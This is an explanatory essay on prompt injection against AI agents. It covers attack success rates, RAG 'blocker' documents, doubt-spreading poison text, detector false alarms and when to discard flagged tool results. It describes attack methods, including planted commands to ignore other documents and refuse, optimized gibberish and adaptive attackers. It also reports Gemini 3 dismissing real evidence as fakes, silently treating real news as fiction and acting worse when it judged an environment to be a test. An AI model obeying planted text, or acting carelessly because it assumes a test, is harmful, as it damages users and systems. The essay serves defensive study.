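Early defences could look effective until attackers adapted. Google DeepMind (2025) found that several published methods showed promise against basic attacks, then designed its evaluations around attackers that adapt. In one such attack, software repeatedly generated commands to plant, discarded those that failed and refined the rest. SecurityWeek reports that this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email task and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

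Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained a stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. In August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time.

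OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol show a similar gap. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. Indirect attacks matter more for agents because they read emails and web pages written by strangers.

Anthropic uses an outside benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder gives the following rates of success for attackers allowed 15 attempts.

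| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that such agents face, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate would be 2.3%. Real attackers look for scenarios that nobody tested, so the true rate may be higher.

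These figures can't be used to rank the companies' models. VentureBeat compared what four developers disclose and found that they use different tests and publish different kinds of document. Results also depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each of 15 attacks had a 3.77% chance of working, and the attempts were independent, at least one would work 44% of the time. But GPT-Red and Gray Swan use different attacks, and repeated attempts are rarely independent, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is about 20 times as vulnerable as Opus 5. OpenAI's percentages also come from its own test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in real use. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2.

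Independent testers still find attacks that work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark gives models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether an attacker can steal data or tamper with systems. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider it tested, and says its benchmark is the only one known to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to find them, but one working attack still shows that a model isn't immune.

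The choice of attacks may also make the models look more secure than they are. Damianakis and Psounis compared standard benchmarks with a public competition in which people attacked an email assistant. The competitors favoured techniques that the benchmarks underrepresent. In that competition and another, only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their goal, but an attacker who can send thousands of emails doesn't need a high success rate.

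### Limiting what a planted command can do

Damianakis and Psounis report that researchers broadly agree that developers can contain prompt injection but not eliminate it. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said the same. Many practitioners assume that no model is safe if it can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. An operator can remove one of these three capabilities. For example, an agent that reads private files and web pages but has no way to send anything can't pass the files to an attacker, even if it obeys a planted command.

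The CaMeL system works out the agent's steps from the user's request and keeps them separate from untrusted data. A command planted on a web page then can't add a step, such as sending an email, even if the model would have obeyed it. The guarantee covers the agent's actions and where its data can go, but false statements on the page can still end up in a summary the user asked for.

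## When distrust itself does the damage

A system can also go wrong by rejecting true input. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model would not accept that it was 2025. Karpathy's account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Karpathy showed the model articles, images and search results from 2025. Gemini called them fakes, claimed Karpathy had made them with generative AI, and cited tiny details in the thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. Once it was on, Gemini searched the internet and accepted the date.

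The odds formula may explain why more evidence didn't help. A picture of a 2025 newspaper supports the date only if the picture is less likely in a hoax than if the date were real. If the model assumes that the user is playing a trick and has an image generator, the picture is about equally likely either way, and so is any further picture. The user doesn't control the search tool, so a hoax explains a search result much less well.

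### Real events treated as fiction

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit it. The summary of the model's reasoning described the newsletter as fiction set in 2025 and treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as imaginary. Gemini then returned the edits without mentioning any of this. Another user reported that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of coding sessions and sometimes doubted its web search results. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem was.

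Karpathy guessed that the early version had an out-of-date system prompt. That can't explain Blair's case, because the prompt there gave the correct date. Blair conjectures that Google trained the model too heavily on evaluations, so it came to expect that anything it saw was a test. Gemini often told Blair that it was more than 99% likely to be in a simulated environment. If Blair is right, the training mix gave Gemini a prior, as the mix of good and bad maps did for ANYmal, but Gemini's prior was badly wrong.

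The date should have been easy to accept. People always use a model after its training data ends, so an accurate prompt will normally give a date later than anything that data covers.

Gemini doubted its input but not its own memory. On a test of factual knowledge cited in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 88% of the time. The figure was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

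Mistaking real events for a test could do more harm when an agent can take actions. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes experiments in which Gemini reasoned that its environment was contrived and took undesired actions anyway, sometimes more often because of that reasoning. It tended to treat the environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. An agent that reasoned this way about a company's real systems could cause damage.

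### One document that blocks an answer

An attacker can also make a system distrust good documents. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted a single "blocker" document that stopped a system from answering a question it had answered before. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. Users are less likely to notice this attack than a false answer, because a refusal contains no claim to check and models often refuse for ordinary reasons.

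Like the texts in PoisonedRAG, a blocker has one part that gets it retrieved and another that affects the answer. The researchers produced the second part in three ways. The first was a plain command to ignore the other documents and refuse. The second was a short text by GPT-4 Turbo, usually without a command. For a question about who owns a hotel in Las Vegas, the text described the ownership as complex, often changing and seldom disclosed. The third came from an automated search that repeatedly changed words and kept whichever version brought the system's reply closest to a refusal. The resulting text was gibberish, but the search required only the ability to ask the system questions and edit one document.

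Across six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the optimized gibberish blocked 28% to 73% of the questions the system had been able to answer. Llama-2-7B was among the easiest to block and Mistral-7B among the hardest. The same documents blocked at most 13% of questions on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also optimized new documents directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each. These documents blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

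A filter can easily catch the gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, averaged 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. Rewording the question before the search also cut the success rate, to between 2% and 16%, but it sometimes changed the meaning. One question about the Hindu festival of Holi came back in Hindi, and Llama-2-7B answered about Passover. Retrieving more genuine documents, ten instead of three, cut the success rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

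### Caution or obedience?

When a model refuses to answer after reading a planted command, it is mostly obeying the command. The hotel text instead gives the model a reason to think that nobody knows the answer. Texts like it blocked between 1% and 53% of questions, usually far fewer than the commands did.

The reason the gibberish works is less clear. Shafran and colleagues suspect that it exploits the models' caution, partly because Llama-2-7B, which a public benchmark rated most trustworthy, was also the easiest to block. But they compared only three models on that benchmark, so the match would happen by chance one time in three.

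They also tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore commands in its documents. The table shows the share of 20 questions blocked when the attacker wanted the system to respond that it lacked information.

| Model and planted text | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, command | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B, gibberish | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, command | 70% | 20% | 0% |
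| Mistral-7B, gibberish | 35% | 50% | 5% |

StruQ stopped most of the commands but none of the gibberish, which suggests that the models don't process the gibberish as an ordinary command. SecAlign stopped nearly all of both. The experiment can't show whether this is because the gibberish works as a disguised command after all or because SecAlign makes a model give less weight to anything strange in a document.

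Some attacks work only if the model is both obedient and cautious. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which planted text redirects the model from the user's harmless question to a dangerous one, which the model then refuses. With GPT-4, this blocked 79% of the questions from HotpotQA and about 25% of those from each of two other sets. A model that ignored the redirection would have no dangerous question to refuse, so training on the instruction hierarchy should help.

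*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that caution alone can do damage. The attack plants a document that contains no command, so an instruction hierarchy offers no protection. The document raises doubts in fluent prose, for instance by suggesting that sources conflict, and the model responds with a vague answer instead of a refusal. When asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", a system under this attack discusses the song but never commits to an answer.

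The researchers had another model score how useful each answer was. They used questions whose answers originally scored at least 4 and counted the attack as successful if the score fell to between 2 and 3.5.

| Model | Document optimized on the same model | Document optimized on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58% | 47% |

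The system retrieved one extra document during the attack, so the planted text didn't push out any genuine ones. The models still had the evidence they had used before, but no longer gave a definite answer. The rates probably overstate the harm, because some hedging is reasonable when one source disputes the others, and an answer could score 3.5 while still mentioning the correct fact. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, which may handle a single doubtful source better.

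The defences that worked against gibberish did little here. On financial questions, the planted documents had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, so a filter for strange text would have removed the genuine documents instead. On one dataset, rewording the question lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 91%. Retrieving ten documents instead of four didn't help any of the three models tested. RobustRAG should do better in principle, because a document that spreads doubt can affect only its own vote.

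### Sixty false alarms for every real one

Filters that look for poisoned tool results can also make an agent reject good input. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) tested a layered defence on seven older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The defence cut the attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%, but it also flagged 5.7% of harmless texts. Most of these contained language resembling instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands.

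A false-positive rate of 5.7% may sound low, but it matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers have poisoned 1 in 1,000 tool results, and a filter with this false-positive rate catches 95% of them. Out of 100,000 results, 100 are poisoned and the filter catches 95. It also flags 5.7% of the 99,900 clean results, which adds 5,694 false alarms:

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 5,694) = 1.6%

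That is about 60 false alarms for each real one. If the errors were independent, an agent that reads 20 clean results during a task would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.943²⁰).

The false-positive rate depends heavily on the detector. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. One detector, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the outputs, including the two-word message "Password updated." If every alarm stopped the task, 59.8% of tasks would fail with no attacker present. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites other AgentDojo figures, in which a detector's false positives cut GPT-4o's success rate on attack-free tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

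The best detector in Liu's test flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs at its normal setting, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of almost 1%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 82.2% of attacks. If 1 in 1,000 outputs were poisoned, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught.

An attacker can also trigger false alarms on purpose to discredit a detector. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) showed this by altering texts so that detectors wrongly reported an attack, while the classifiers they protected usually still gave the right answer.

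### When to discard a suspicious result

Whether an agent should discard a flagged result depends on what each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that the result is poisoned. Discarding it is better on average when

cost of using a poisoned result / cost of losing a good one > (1 − P) / P

After one alarm from the filter above, the right-hand side is about 60. Discarding the result makes sense only if using a poisoned one would do at least 60 times as much harm as losing a good one. That may be true of a bank transfer but is unlikely for a restaurant's opening hours.

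Adding a second check quickly changes this. The figures in the table hold if every check has the same error rates as the first, the checks' errors are independent, and the agent acts only if every check flags the result.

| Checks that flag the result | Alarms per 100,000 results | Share that are real | Poisoned results missed, out of 100 | Cost ratio needed to discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,789 | 1.6% | 5 | 60 |
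| 2 | 415 | 22% | 10 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 104 | 82% | 14 | 0.2 |

An independent check is hard to get. Running the same detector again would probably repeat its mistake, and two detectors trained on similar data may both flag the same harmless manual. Asking a model for general doubts doesn't help either, since it will doubt clean data too. Checking a different source is more useful. Search provided one for Karpathy, and searching the source code provided one for the agents with a poisoned database.

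We can also use these numbers to decide when to involve a person. If someone spent a minute on each alarm, reviewing every result flagged by one check would take about 96 hours per 100,000 results. Reviewing only those that failed two checks would take about 7 hours and still catch 90 of the 100 poisoned results. While waiting for a reply, the agent can continue work that doesn't depend on the doubtful result and hold back actions it can't undo.

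These figures depend on how common attacks are. If attackers had poisoned 1 result in 10, a single alarm would be right 65% of the time, and discarding would make sense much more often.

Discarding a whole result also loses its useful parts. An agent can sometimes ignore the planted part and use the rest. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes an agent trained to do this. With Qwen3.6-27B and no attack, it completed 92.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 93.8% for the undefended model. Its success rate on the user's tasks fell from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90% against attackers that adapted to it.

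Keeping the useful part of a page that contains a planted command also denies attackers a way to hide information. If a filter drops every page with an obvious planted command, someone who wants to hide a page of bad reviews only has to post such a command in the comments. The filter would then keep the reviews from the agent, as a blocker document would.

Ramakrishnan and Balaji recommend that a system tell the user when it leaves something out and offer a way to refine the request. They also recommend logging the alarms, because a sudden increase may be the first sign of a real attack.
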